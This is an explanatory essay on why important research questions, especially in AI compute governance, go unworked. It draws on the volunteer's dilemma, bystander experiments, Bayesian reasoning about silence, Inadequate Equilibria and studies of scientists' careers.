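In this game, a larger group is more likely to lose the benefit, because each person volunteers less often and the greater number of people doesn't make up for it. For a person to be indifferent between volunteering and waiting, the chance that all the others wait must be c/b, or 20%, however many others there are. In a group of two, each person waits 20% of the time, so the chance that both wait and the benefit is lost is 4%. In a group of thirty, each person waits about 95% of the time, so the chance that everyone waits is about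 95% of 20%, or 19%.

The group of thirty also wastes effort. About 49% of the time, two or more people volunteer when one would have been enough. So the same group can neglect one task and duplicate another without anyone being lazy or foolish. Its members gain nothing on average by leaving things to each other, since each gets b − c, the same as by volunteering every time. With a rota, each would get the benefit every time but volunteer only one time in thirty.

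In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested this in a laboratory with groups of various sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but the predicted rise in groups with no volunteer did not appear. In other experiments, with groups of up to about 100 people, players volunteered more often than the theory predicts in most conditions.

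In a large group, a little extra willingness to volunteer makes a big difference. If each of thirty people volunteers 10% of the time instead of 5.4%, the chance that nobody does falls from 19% to 4%, the same as for the two people in the table. Players may volunteer more than they should because they enjoy helping or because they make mistakes. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) offers another explanation, which is that people dislike gambles whose odds are unknown. If they dislike such gambles somewhat, a small group may still become less reliable as it grows, but in a large enough group somebody is certain to act. In these large groups, some members always volunteer and others never do, as experimenters have also observed.

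The street footage and the laboratory games support the same conclusion. The evidence is good that a person does less when others could act, but much weaker that a large group fails more often than a small one. If thirty capable people knew about a neglected question and about each other, diffusion of responsibility alone would probably not stop all of them from working on it for long.

### What changes when the problem is research

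Fischer and colleagues found that people hold back more when there is no danger. A missing study of how to monitor cloud companies puts nobody in immediate danger, so diffusion of responsibility should be stronger for research than for a street fight. They also found that the effect is weaker among people who know each other, so it may be weaker in a small field. These inferences extrapolate from experiments about seizures and violent men, none of which measured how people choose research topics.

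Researchers also have more time than the six minutes the students on the intercom had, because a question that nobody takes up this year will still be there next year. If thirty people faced the game in the table afresh every year, the chance that nobody had acted after three years would be under 1%. In that case, the likely harm is delay, as it was for the victim on the intercom. A delay of a year or two can still matter a great deal if governments write the rules in the meantime. People also may not decide afresh each year. None of Darley and Latané's students who had waited more than three minutes after the seizure went on to report it, and a researcher who once assumed that someone else was working on a problem may never reconsider.

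The game also assumes that everyone is equally able to do the job, which is rarely true in research. Darley and Latané distinguish direct help, such as rescuing a drowning swimmer, from reporting an emergency to someone qualified. The students in their experiment only had to report, which anyone could do by walking down a corridor. Designing a chip that resists tampering is direct help, and few people have the training for it. But a person without that training can still report the gap, as Anderljung and Carlier did when they put compute on a public list of research ideas.

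Differences in skill could even solve the dilemma. If everyone knew who was best placed to do the work, that person would know it fell to them, and the others could work on something else. This solution fails when each person imagines someone better qualified who either doesn't exist or imagines the same about another person.

The game assumes that a second volunteer adds nothing, as when two people call the same ambulance, but this is rarely true in research. Two researchers can study different parts of a question or check each other's results. Logarithmic returns are only a rough guide for such a small field, but they suggest that the second researcher adds a great deal. Even when it is true, then, "somebody is already working on it" is a weak reason to stay away, though it would be a much better one if a hundred people were working on it.

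Early researchers can also make the work easier for those who follow, for example by releasing a dataset. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) analyses a version of the game in which the burden on each volunteer falls steeply as more people volunteer. If the burden is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to succeed, even though each member still has less reason to act. Some researchers may face no burden, because they can earn a salary and a reputation by opening up a new subject. They have no dilemma as long as somebody will pay for the work.

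The most important difference is probably that a researcher can't see who else has noticed the problem. *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes an experiment by Kyle Thomas and colleagues at Harvard that shows why this matters. More than 2,000 people, in groups of two or five, played merchants who each earned a dollar a day. Sometimes the market manager needed one merchant's help. Whoever helped lost half a day's earnings, but if nobody did, every merchant lost the whole dollar.

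The researchers varied what the merchants knew about each other. When a loudspeaker announced the request, so everyone knew that everyone else had heard it, people in groups of five helped less than people in pairs, as usual. A player was more likely to help after learning of the request privately and knowing the others had not heard it. A player was less likely to help when the others knew about the request but did not know that the player knew, since the others then had reason to think the job was theirs and the player could leave it to them.

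A researcher who notices a gap seldom knows which of these situations applies. The whole field may have heard about the gap at a conference, or it may be visible only to someone with unusual training. The researcher has to guess how many others could act, and the formula for the volunteer's dilemma shows how much harm a bad guess can do. If only three people could do a piece of work, the cost is again a fifth of the benefit, and all three know how many they are, the chance that nobody acts is 9%. If each of them instead believes that thirty people could do it, each volunteers only about 5% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 85%. That chance would be much lower if there really were thirty, because the other twenty-seven might also volunteer.

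### Do people in AI make this mistake?

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks people leave important work undone because they assume someone else will do it. In *Beat the bystander effect with minimal social pressure*, he writes that he has watched this effect wreck dozens of volunteer groups, many of them in effective altruism. He distinguishes it from selfishness, since it affects people who sincerely want to help. He also claims that many hundreds of people have decided not to research the risk that AI could destroy humanity because they think somebody else would do it better. He says they don't consider the problem unimportant or hopeless.

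Critch had heard this reason from more than a dozen people and extrapolated to "many hundreds." The conversations show that people do give this reason, but the larger number is a guess. Some may have given it because it sounds modest and ends the conversation. Others may have been right, since a person with no talent for research can do more good in another job. But the fact that someone else could do the work better is no reason to expect that they will, so anyone who gives up a problem on these grounds should be able to name that person.

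His main example is a smaller one, an email thread among volunteers. Alice asks whether anyone wants to get permission to put up a poster. Bob thinks he would do it better than about 60% of the group, so he waits for Charlotte, who he thinks would do it better still. Charlotte reasons the same way about someone else, nobody answers, and the group forgets about the poster. In a room, Alice would have noticed the silence within five seconds and asked somebody by name. By email, she can't tell whether people are declining or just haven't replied yet. Research is more like the email thread than the room, but in research nobody has even asked for a volunteer.

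The people Critch described knew the work was unfinished but thought they were the wrong people to do it. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that people who watch AI from a distance make a different mistake by overestimating how many researchers work on alignment. Everyone they follow online seems to be worrying about AI, and they hear of a wealthy movement that has made the subject its main cause, so they conclude that the field must have plenty of researchers. Aschenbrenner said he had believed this himself until he saw the field up close.

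He compared an estimate of 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, 30,000 of whom had attended a single conference in 2021. At OpenAI, by his count, about seven of some 400 staff were on the team working on how to align systems more capable than humans. These numbers are now out of date, and the 2025 headcount of technical safety researchers was twice as high. He also thought that most of the 300 were not working on the hardest part of the problem, so even a correct headcount would have overstated the effort going into that part.

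Aschenbrenner's figures show that the field was small. His claim that outsiders believed it was large rests on his own former opinion and his impression of other people's, since he didn't survey any outsiders. The claim is still plausible, because public discussion of AI risk is much more visible than the number of people working on it. If he was right, talking about a problem can make it look less neglected without adding any researchers. One reader of his post feared that the same could happen between countries, with China leaving AI safety to clever Americans who had not solved it, but offered no evidence that Chinese officials think this way.

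People can also be mistaken about what an organisation does. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, replied to someone who assumed that existing groups had AI policy covered. The commenter imagined someone dropping an idea for regulating AI in medicine because Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank whose name sounds broad enough to include medical AI, already exists. The commenter guessed that CSET's staff would be surprised by this, because they work on national security and have no plans to regulate medicine, and that they would not mind if somebody else took it on.

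The commenter did not ask CSET, and the example is invented, but it shows what information was missing. The commenter knew of no public record of what each organisation considers its job, what it has decided to leave to others, and which subjects nobody covers as a result. Organisations have good reasons to advertise their work but little reason to list the subjects they leave out. An outsider who sees a dozen institutes with "AI" and "policy" in their names may assume that together they cover the whole subject, when each works on only one part of it.

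The same commenter also saw a problem with avoiding subjects that others already work on. A business that sees a competitor making money from lemonade will often start selling it too, but people who want to do good tend to look for something nobody else is doing. That is sensible when so much is undone, but it can leave a subject to whoever arrived first, even if someone else would now do it better. It may also lead a new organisation to work on the twelfth most important problem when the most important one has only one organisation and could use a second.

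Some of this should be easier to fix than selfishness, because the people involved already want to help. Yudkowsky says that telling people about the bystander effect makes them less prone to it, though he wonders what happens in a crowd where everyone has heard of it. Presumably each person could still expect someone else to act.

Critch's remedies don't depend on who has read about the effect. He advises Alice to ask Bob by name and make clear that Bob is free to refuse. If Bob says no, she knows the job is still open and can ask Charlotte. If she doesn't know whom to ask, she can ask one person to find a volunteer. If she prefers an open call, she should give the group a deadline. If she doubts that the poster is worth putting up, she should say so and invite others to disagree, because otherwise nobody can tell her doubts from a lack of volunteers.

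The same approach works for research. Someone with an idea about medical AI can write to CSET and ask whether anyone there is working on it or plans to. A "no" would rule out one group that might have been doing the work, though others still could be. Heim did much the same when he asked around about compute.

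## Reading silence as a sign that an idea is bad

The people Critch described assumed that somebody else would do the work. Heim could find nobody working on compute, and he took this as evidence against the idea. "I guess I must be wrong if nobody's working on this," he recalled thinking. A search that finds nothing can correct the belief that the work is under way, but it makes Heim's mistake worse, because each failed search looks like another reason to drop the idea.

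In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin replied that a couple of years earlier the whole field had consisted of dozens of people at best. He asked how likely it was that one of "those 30 people" knew about compute and had the energy to start a new research agenda. Heim agreed that he hadn't thought it through, and wondered how likely he should have considered it, before searching, that somebody would be working on compute.

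### What the silence of thirty people is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns Wiblin's reply into a calculation. It compares how likely the silence would be if the idea were good with how likely it would be if the idea were bad. Suppose that n people have noticed an idea, that each would take it up with probability q if it were good, and that nobody would take up a bad one. If they decide independently, a good idea goes unworked with probability (1 − q)^n, and a bad idea always does. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that the idea is good, and then learns that nobody is working on it, should now believe it with probability

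(1 − q)^n / [1 + (1 − q)^n].

Wiblin mentioned two requirements, so q depends on two numbers, both invented here. If one person in 25 knows enough about hardware, and one in ten of those people would start a new agenda, q is 0.4%.

| People who noticed | Chance that nobody takes up a good idea | Belief that the idea is good |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 89% | 47% |
| 300 | 30% | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |

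In a field of thirty people, even an excellent idea would probably have nobody working on it, so the lack of work should barely have lowered Heim's confidence in the idea. If the field had 3,000 people, the same lack of work would be close to proof that the idea was bad.

How confident someone should be after seeing the silence also depends on how confident they were before. An engineer who has studied the trend in compute and is 80% sure that it matters should still be about 55% sure after learning that 300 people have left it alone.

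The table also assumes, too generously, that researchers never work on bad ideas. If they take up bad ideas half as often as good ones, silence among 300 people lowers a 50% belief that an idea is good to 35%, rather than the table's 23%. If they take up both equally often, silence is no evidence that an idea is bad, no matter how many people there are.

Heim had a better argument, that somebody should at least have listed compute as an open question. Listing a question takes far less effort than starting a research agenda. If each of the thirty had a 5% chance of listing a good idea and no chance of listing a bad one, finding no mention would lower a 50% belief that the idea was good to 18%. That would be a fair reason for doubt, but Heim's search had probably missed Hwang's paper.

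Both the number of people and q change as a field grows. The Washington meeting where Heim spoke in 2025 drew perhaps 250 people, some of them hardware engineers. With q still at 0.4%, silence among 250 people would lower a 50% belief to 27%. If one in five of them knew hardware, q would be 2%, and the belief would fall below 1%. A newcomer who is as confident as Heim was in 2021 could therefore be wrong in a larger field with more engineers, at least on questions that most of those people have considered.

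### When people copy one another

The formula treats each person's decision as separate evidence. Suppose instead that 270 of the 300 people do what Heim nearly did, and drop the idea after finding that nobody they respect is working on it. They would do this whether the idea was good or bad, so only the other thirty decisions are evidence of its quality. The probability that the idea is good should then be 47%, not 23%.

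Economists call it an information cascade when people set aside their own judgement because of what others chose before them, and those who come later do the same. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be good or bad, and researchers consider it one at a time. Each forms an impression that is right two times in three, sees what earlier researchers did, and takes up the idea if it seems more likely to be good than bad. If the two seem equally likely, the researcher follows their own impression.

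The first two researchers have unfavourable impressions of the idea and pass. The third has a favourable impression but can infer that the first two did not. With one favourable impression against two unfavourable ones, the idea has a one-in-three chance of being good, so the third researcher passes too. The third would have passed with either impression, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and faces the same calculation.

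After 3,000 researchers have passed on the idea, their choices still reflect only the first two impressions. An outsider who counts them as 3,000 independent rejections will think the idea is worthless, when it has a 20% chance of being good. There is a one-in-nine chance that the first two impressions of a good idea will both be unfavourable. The researchers in the example all reason soundly, but the group loses information because they see each other's choices and not the impressions behind them.

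Researchers often can't tell whether others considered an idea and rejected it or never thought of it. If every newcomer assumes that a lack of work means the idea was rejected, it can go unstudied for years even though nobody has ever evaluated it.

A related problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one opinion but believe that most of the others hold the opposite, because nobody speaks up. Unlike people in a cascade, who come to doubt the idea themselves, they may still think it is good but take the others' silence for doubt. The people in the smoky room similarly took each other's calm faces for a lack of concern.

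One person can correct this misreading by asking openly. Heim says the people he asked about compute raised no objection. They may have privately thought it a good idea all along, but they may just as well never have thought about it before he asked, so his story isn't good evidence that pluralistic ignorance had kept the field empty.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate systems

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) approaches the problem by looking at what people compete for. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) explains the book's starting point with a $20 bill on the floor of Grand Central Station. If the bill has been there for a week, thousands of people have walked past it, so something must be wrong with it. A neglected research question can look like that bill, but Yudkowsky thinks the comparison is often false. He distinguishes three properties that a system might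 have.

A market is efficient if you can't predict whether its prices will, on average, rise or fall. When investors know that a share is too cheap, they buy it until it no longer is. When it is too expensive, they can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later for less. Either way, their trades correct the price, so an amateur who thinks Microsoft's share price is obviously wrong should doubt their own judgment.

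A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from its mistakes, even obvious ones. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 professional investors who expect a fall. Nobody can sell a house short, so the investors can only stay away while the optimists bid against each other. Houses can therefore stay overpriced for years, but underpriced houses are rare because any investor can buy one.

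Adequacy concerns what a system achieves. A system is adequate at saving lives, for example, if the people in it have already taken the obvious, cheap ways of saving them. Yudkowsky's example of an inadequate system is hospitals' failure to prevent infections from the tubes they place in patients' large veins. He says these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year, and that staff could at least halve them by following a five-item checklist that included washing their hands. Hospitals took many years to adopt such precautions widely. The precautions were already known, but the people who could have introduced them had little to gain.

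He applies the same reasoning to academic research. Suppose that researchers will take on any project likely to earn them at least two citations per day of work, and that funders want prestige for their money. A project that would help many people but bring neither citations nor prestige will go undone, even though everyone can see it. If the researchers alone had the wrong incentives, one public-spirited researcher could take the project to a willing funder. But when the funders also have the wrong incentives, a public-spirited researcher can't get the money, and a public-spirited funder can't find a qualified researcher.

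Yudkowsky admits that the model is a caricature, but it shows what silence can be evidence of. If people compete for citations, a question nobody works on would probably earn few of them. That makes it a bad question only to the extent that useful work gets cited. In policy research, people also compete for the attention of officials and journalists. A newcomer who thinks nobody has compared American and Chinese chip production should doubt it, because that comparison would get plenty of attention. A study of how a regulator could audit a cloud company's customer records might be just as useful and get much less attention.

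Investors could act on the importance of compute years before there was a field to study how to govern it. Wiblin told Heim that people had said to him six or eight years earlier that compute would be a massive deal, and that he had bought Nvidia shares. Anyone who believed this could do the same in minutes, and if enough people did, the share price would rise to reflect it. But someone who believed that governments would one day need to monitor chips had nothing to buy, and had to do the research themselves or persuade somebody else to. Wiblin pointed out that the people who foresaw the importance of compute were mostly not experts in it.

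Thomas Hochman makes a bolder claim about policy in general. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *One Year in DC* (2025), written a year after he graduated from college, he writes that there is no efficient market for policy. Nobody may be working on a huge problem while many policy people work on a minor one, so in his view neglect is no evidence that a problem is small. He concludes that anyone who chooses topics carefully will always find opportunities.

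Hochman's examples involve tedious work. One colleague sends hundreds of freedom-of-information requests to state and local bodies, such as port authorities, to trace foreign influence over infrastructure. Hochman himself spent a summer and early autumn phoning state environmental departments to find out how they used flexible permits. He called the work soul-destroying, but says it led to an executive order, a law and several other bills. If he is right, others had probably avoided the subject because it was boring.

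Hochman is describing his own successes, and other people may have been pressing for the same measures. He also goes too far in saying that neglect is no evidence at all, since the calculation above shows that it can be strong evidence in a large field. But he is right that policy lacks the mechanism that corrects share prices. Nobody can make money by betting against an overcrowded topic, so it can stay overcrowded, just as the houses in Yudkowsky's town can stay overpriced. Topics can also stay neglected for longer than houses stay underpriced, because the person who spots a neglected topic usually can't keep much of the value of working on it.

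Yudkowsky's theory is less encouraging to newcomers than Hochman's. If a system neglects something because of its incentives, whoever takes it up will face the same incentives. Yudkowsky's wife had a winter depression that standard light boxes hadn't helped, and he wondered whether much more light would. He searched the web, found no sign that anyone had tried it, and hung more than a hundred LED bulbs in their apartment anyway. He reports that this mostly cured her. One patient proves little about a treatment, but the test was cheaper than sending her to Chile for four months. He didn't try to interest researchers in the result, because he assumed that something harder to fix than a lack of ideas had kept them from trying it. Similarly, someone who finds a real gap in AI governance may be able to write a useful paper on it but not make a living from the subject.

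### The case for deferring to others

Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes the book as a meditation on when, if ever, one can reasonably act as if one knows better than the leading experts. Some of the book's other readers would answer "hardly ever". *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that in virtually all cases people should give their own impression of an issue very little weight and follow the balance of opinion among those at least as well placed to judge it. One of its examples is day trading, in which amateurs lose money by trusting their sense that they have spotted something.

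In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "modest epistemology" and objects that it can excuse almost any policy. He had thought for years that the Bank of Japan was harming the economy by creating too little money. A modest person would look for reasons the Bank might be right, such as Japan's ageing population or its large government debt. The Bank later changed course, and Alexander writes that the economy improved instantly and that most people now side with the critics.

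One policy change can't settle such a large question, because many other things affect growth. It is also an odd example of defying the experts, because a large group of well-informed people already agreed with Yudkowsky. By his own account, Japanese share prices jumped as soon as investors learned that the Bank would create more money. He had reason to trust the investors over the central bankers, whose reputations would suffer more if an unorthodox policy failed than if a conventional one did. Lewis could accept most of this, since it amounts to choosing carefully whom to defer to.

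Alexander admired the book's account of how systems fail but found its attack on modesty the most disappointing part. He defends the outside view, which means asking how often people in your position turn out to be right. His father used to leave time-share sales presentations convinced that he should buy one. Each time, the family reminded him that buyers always regretted it, and he agreed not to buy, although he still found the pitch convincing. Yudkowsky had said he would take modesty more seriously if its advocates achieved great things. Alexander answers that modesty protects people from mistakes like buying a time-share, and avoiding such mistakes doesn't make anyone famous.

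*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a review that shares the book's title, similarly accepts that people misuse the outside view but says Yudkowsky goes "a bit overboard" in attacking it. The two sides also disagree about the evidence. One commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* thought the track record of Yudkowsky and his circle was very strong and therefore counted against modesty, but understood Lewis to treat the same record as his best evidence for it.

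Yudkowsky concedes that a person who relaxes their self-doubt even slightly can invent an argument that any given system is inadequate. Someone who wants to work on a pet idea has a strong motive to do so. Alexander describes a first-year biology student who thinks she has had a great insight into DNA while reading her textbook. Thousands of biologists know the same material and would like to win a Nobel Prize, so even if she can find no flaw in her theory, she should assume that it is wrong or already published.

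Heim's position was different from hers. Few if any of the thirty people in his field knew much about hardware, and there was no prize for taking up compute. More importantly, Lewis's argument is about people's opinions, and people who have never considered a question have no opinion to defer to. A modest person in Heim's place should have asked others in the field what they thought, as he eventually did. If several had considered compute and rejected it for reasons he couldn't answer, he would have had good grounds to stop.

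A stronger reason for caution is that some ideas go undiscussed because people tried them and failed. Heim later learned that people had looked into compute before him without finishing their projects. Some had got stuck, while others had gone to work on the subject in government and stopped discussing it with outsiders. If most had got stuck, a newcomer should expect to struggle too, but if most had gone into government, the work was evidently valuable to someone. Heim would have seen the same lack of papers in both cases.

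How much certainty a person needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Losing two weeks to a bad research question is much less serious than buying a bad time-share, which the buyer may pay for over years. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 23% chance of being good, the figure for silence among 300 people, and could find out in two weeks whether it is. Looking into it is worthwhile if a good idea would be worth more to them than about nine weeks of work, as many questions in a young field would be. Publishing an idea that could help somebody do harm calls for more caution, because a mistake would hurt other people.

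### When silence is informative

Silence about an idea is strong evidence against it if many people noticed the idea, were able to work on it, would have gained by doing so, and judged it independently. Any work they did or objections they found must also be likely to have become known. If one of these conditions fails badly, the silence can be weak evidence even when the others hold. For example, a thousand people who lack the necessary training add almost nothing to the evidence.

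Suppose a newcomer has an idea for a simple graph based on Epoch AI's published data on training compute, and finds that nobody has published it. Many researchers know the data, the graph would take an afternoon to make, and a striking one would spread quickly. Most likely, somebody tried it and found that the data were too patchy or the result was dull. The newcomer can still make the graph, but shouldn't plan a career around it.

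Now suppose the newcomer finds no public test of whether an attacker could extract the secret key that a chip uses to prove its location. Such a test requires expensive chips, a laboratory and skills that few policy researchers have, and a manufacturer that ran one might not publish the result. The lack of a public test is therefore very weak evidence about whether one is worth doing.

For the many cases in between, Heim advises people to accept that an idea no one has covered may not be a good one, but to show it to others and see what they say. He expects a field this young to have more unsolved problems than solved ones. In 2021 a newcomer could have asked most of the field about an idea within a few weeks. Now they would have to choose whom to ask, and an engineer who has tried something similar will be more helpful than many people who have never thought about it.

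## Why those who notice a gap often lack the skills or time to fill it

A person can correctly notice that nobody is working on an important question and still be unable to do the work. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin suggested that this had happened with compute, because the people who noticed its importance knew more about algorithms than about chips.

### Who knew what

Heim thought anyone who followed machine learning could have seen signs that compute would become important. OpenAI openly bet that models would keep improving as they grew, so people who expected the company to become important should have expected the same of compute. But a researcher who knows that a model needs 10,000 chips may not know how a regulator could find them. Heim also said that until about 2022, many technical people who worried about AI were hardly aware of AI governance and assumed they would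 work on alignment.

Chip engineers had the missing knowledge, but they tend to specialise narrowly. According to Heim, every part is so hard that an engineer may spend a whole career on one, and nobody sees the whole. An engineer could know more about chip memory than anyone in government and never have a reason to think about export licences.

Policy staff knew how to write a rule but not what numbers to put in it. Heim needed technical details for his own work, such as how many chips a training cluster has, how they are connected and how much energy they use. He often couldn't get these from AI companies, whose staff have to keep them confidential. Officials also spend their time on this year's and next year's problems, and Wiblin thought it was hard for anyone drafting legislation to look five or ten years ahead.

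Some of the people who noticed the gap did have relevant skills. Khan at CSET understood both semiconductors and policy, and Wiblin guessed that somebody in national security had been thinking about chip restrictions long before 2022. But most of that expertise went into the question of China's access to chips, and far fewer people could have designed an inspection of a data centre.

### Two common skills, one rare combination

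A question can go unworked even when each of the skills it needs is fairly common. Suppose, using invented shares, that 1,000 people have noticed a question, that 5% of them know hardware and 10% know policy, and that one in ten of those with the skills to work on it would do so. As in the calculation about silence, the chance that nobody takes up the question is (1 − s)^1,000, where s is each person's chance of being both able and willing. If the question needs both skills, s is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.05%, assuming people who know hardware are as likely as the others to know policy.

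| What the question needs | People able to do it | Chance that nobody takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| policy only | 100 | 0.004% |
| hardware only | 50 | 0.7% |
| both, if the skills are unrelated | 5 | 61% |
| both, if only 2% of those who know hardware know policy | 1 | 90% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since someone who spends years learning to design chips has less time to learn how a ministry works.

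Two people can share the work. The 50 hardware people and 100 policy people could form about 5,000 pairs. If one pair in a thousand met and agreed to work on the question, the chance that nobody took it up this way would be under 1%. If only one pair in ten thousand did, that chance would be about 61%, no better than waiting for one person with both skills. Whether anyone works on the question therefore depends on how often the two groups meet, and their training rarely brings them together. Heim recalled that "interdisciplinary" work at university had meant a computer engineer working with a power engineer. He met lawyers and treaty specialists only after he changed fields.

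### Busy veterans and newcomers without standing

At 20, Wiblin wondered why people of 50 weren't working on the problems he could see coming. He later realised that they were busy. Thirty years earlier they had picked the problems that looked important, and they had spent their careers becoming good at solving them. He concluded that guessing what will matter next falls largely to people who don't yet have full-time jobs.

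Heim, who had been in the field for only a few years, agreed. He asked himself when he had last thought about the next ten or twenty years instead of dealing with urgent problems. He hadn't found time to write down his list of open research questions, and he asked listeners to hold him to publishing it within two months.

These are two people's impressions, but researchers have studied how scientists change topics over a career. The closest case is machine learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) traced the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the top machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. When deep learning took over after 2012, scientists who were already successful or belonged to established teams were slower to adopt it. Those who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but after the change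 those papers had less impact.

That mostly fits Wiblin's account, but Bao and colleagues suspect that position often matters more than age. They note that senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors did. A successful researcher of 35 may be as tied to a topic as one of 60. Staying with a topic can also be sensible, because employers and funders reward steady output. If anything, moving to deep learning should have been easier than moving into compute governance, because it meant learning new methods within the same profession and the leading conferences welcomed the results.

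People who range widely seem to pay for it in output. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how the number of fields F in which a scientist has published grows with the number of papers N:

F ∝ N^β

A high β means a scientist keeps entering new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers multiplied his fields by about 1.65. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23, so each doubling multiplied his by 1.17. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the quarter with the highest β published substantially fewer papers a year at every career stage than the quarter with the lowest. The share of such generalists among new scientists fell during the twentieth century in all ten disciplines studied. Students also tend to resemble their advisers, so a field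 of specialists will mostly train more specialists.

Lin and colleagues also conclude that generalists stay innovative for longer, but this finding is less secure because it relies on the disruption index. The index gives a paper a high score if later papers cite it without citing the works it drew on. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), a response to another study of ageing scientists, argues that the index picks up differences in how people cite and can't show that anyone overturned an idea. Lin and colleagues' findings on output and on the decline of generalists don't depend on the index.

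Some evidence suggests that scientists benefit from changing direction. *Become a better you* (2021), a study of more than 14,000 scientists, reports that those who changed direction more were more likely to gain citations, while those who stayed on a topic did not publish faster. This is a correlation, and people may be most willing to change direction when they have good reason to expect success. People who changed direction, failed and stopped publishing would also be hard to include in such a comparison.

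*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) links frequent switching in the first twelve years of a career to fewer papers and fewer citations per paper. Later in a career, frequent switching is associated with more papers, but still fewer citations per paper. This complicates the division of labour Wiblin had in mind, because the people with the most freedom to explore may also lose the most by doing so.

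Newcomers to a field are at a disadvantage even before they start. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed all 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject. After allowing for grades and other differences, the average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%, a small effect about equal to that of a grade average 0.06 points lower. Those who got in also graduated at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time. They published and were cited about as much as other students, so the university had no obvious benefit to offset the risk of admitting them.

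A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, although on the study's main measure this result could be due to chance. Such an effect would make sense if newcomers mainly lack standing. Heim had a mentor at CSET for his first work on compute, but many engineers with the same idea would have known nobody to ask.

Money alone may not persuade established people to change fields. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that scientists avoid large changes of topic even when offered substantial grants to work on a particular subject. All of these studies follow academics through their degrees and papers, so they don't cover an engineer who leaves a chip company for a ministry. That engineer may have to give up much more pay than an academic who changes topic.

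### Too few technical people in government

By 2024 the shortage of technical knowledge was visible in AI laws and policies. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared the EU's AI Act, two American policy documents and two Chinese regulations with the methods that engineers could supply. Many of the rules depended on tools that were immature or didn't exist. For example, regulators could not verify whether someone was training a model large enough to fall under the reporting rules. The AI Act also required developers to test their most capable models for serious risks, but nobody had designed tests for many of those risks.

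Each of these is a technical research problem that arises from a legal text. A machine-learning researcher could work on it but would have little reason to read the regulation, while a lawyer who knew the regulation well might assume the tool existed.

Reuel and colleagues also looked for evidence on staffing and found little. Their main figure, from a survey published in 2017, was that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65% went to companies and more than 25% stayed in universities. This leaves out engineers without doctorates, who may be just as useful to an agency that licenses chips. They explain the shortage by noting that government pays much less than industry and that academics who take on policy work may wait longer for a permanent post.

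Regulators who don't understand a technology can misjudge its risks. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had not fully grasped the risks of the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software was wrongly classed as low-risk and so escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed, so more expertise might not have been enough. But officials who sort AI systems into risk classes, as the AI Act requires, could easily make the same kind of mistake.

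A regulator can pay outside experts instead of employing its own. Private auditors can offer better salaries than a ministry, but in 2024 there were too few of them as well. Many AI rules also refer to technical standards, and the committees that write those standards rely heavily on experts from the companies that must follow them. This works well enough when everyone wants the same thing, such as devices that can connect to each other, but it is riskier when a strict standard would cost the experts' employers money.

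Governments had started to recruit technical staff by then. The United States had announced a national drive to hire AI specialists, the EU's AI Office had prioritized technical skills in its first round of hiring, and fellowships such as TechCongress and Horizon had placed technical people in American policy jobs. Heim's complaint in May 2025 that few people in Washington could make sense of DeepSeek suggests that the shortage had persisted despite these efforts, though this is only one person's view of a single episode. A figure from 2017 can't show how severe the shortage is in 2026. Better measures would be how long agencies take to fill technical posts and how many fellows stay in government after their placements end.

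### Translating between engineers and officials

Heim told Wiblin that much of his work had been "literally translation work". He talked to the specialists, "the people in the basements", worked out what their knowledge meant for governance, and told policy people what he thought they should do.

Translation goes in both directions. Suppose an official wants to know which customers of a cloud company are training large models, but isn't allowed to read their data. An engineer can't do much with that request. A translator might instead ask whether power consumption and network traffic alone are enough to distinguish training from everyday use of a model. Reuel and colleagues list a very similar question as an open research problem. If the engineer answers that they usually are, unless the customer tries to disguise the training, the translator still has to explain what that means for the rule.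 The official may need inspections for suspicious cases and should expect some false alarms.

Translators also make it more likely that the right people meet. In the invented example above, someone who knew 20 of the hardware people and 50 of the policy people could introduce 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 possible pairs. By Heim's description, GovAI's three-month fellowships work partly this way, since he supplies technical knowledge and the fellow may bring knowledge of governance.

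He thought it was easier to learn the technical side before policy, as he had done, than the other way round. But he admitted that people who cover more ground know less about each part of it. A translator therefore has to know when to consult a specialist. Mistakes can be hard to catch, because the official can't check the engineering and the engineer may never see the resulting rule. An agency that relies on a single translator may find out that the advice was wrong only when a company fails to comply, or complies in a way that nobody intended.

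## Where institutions direct effort and what they leave out

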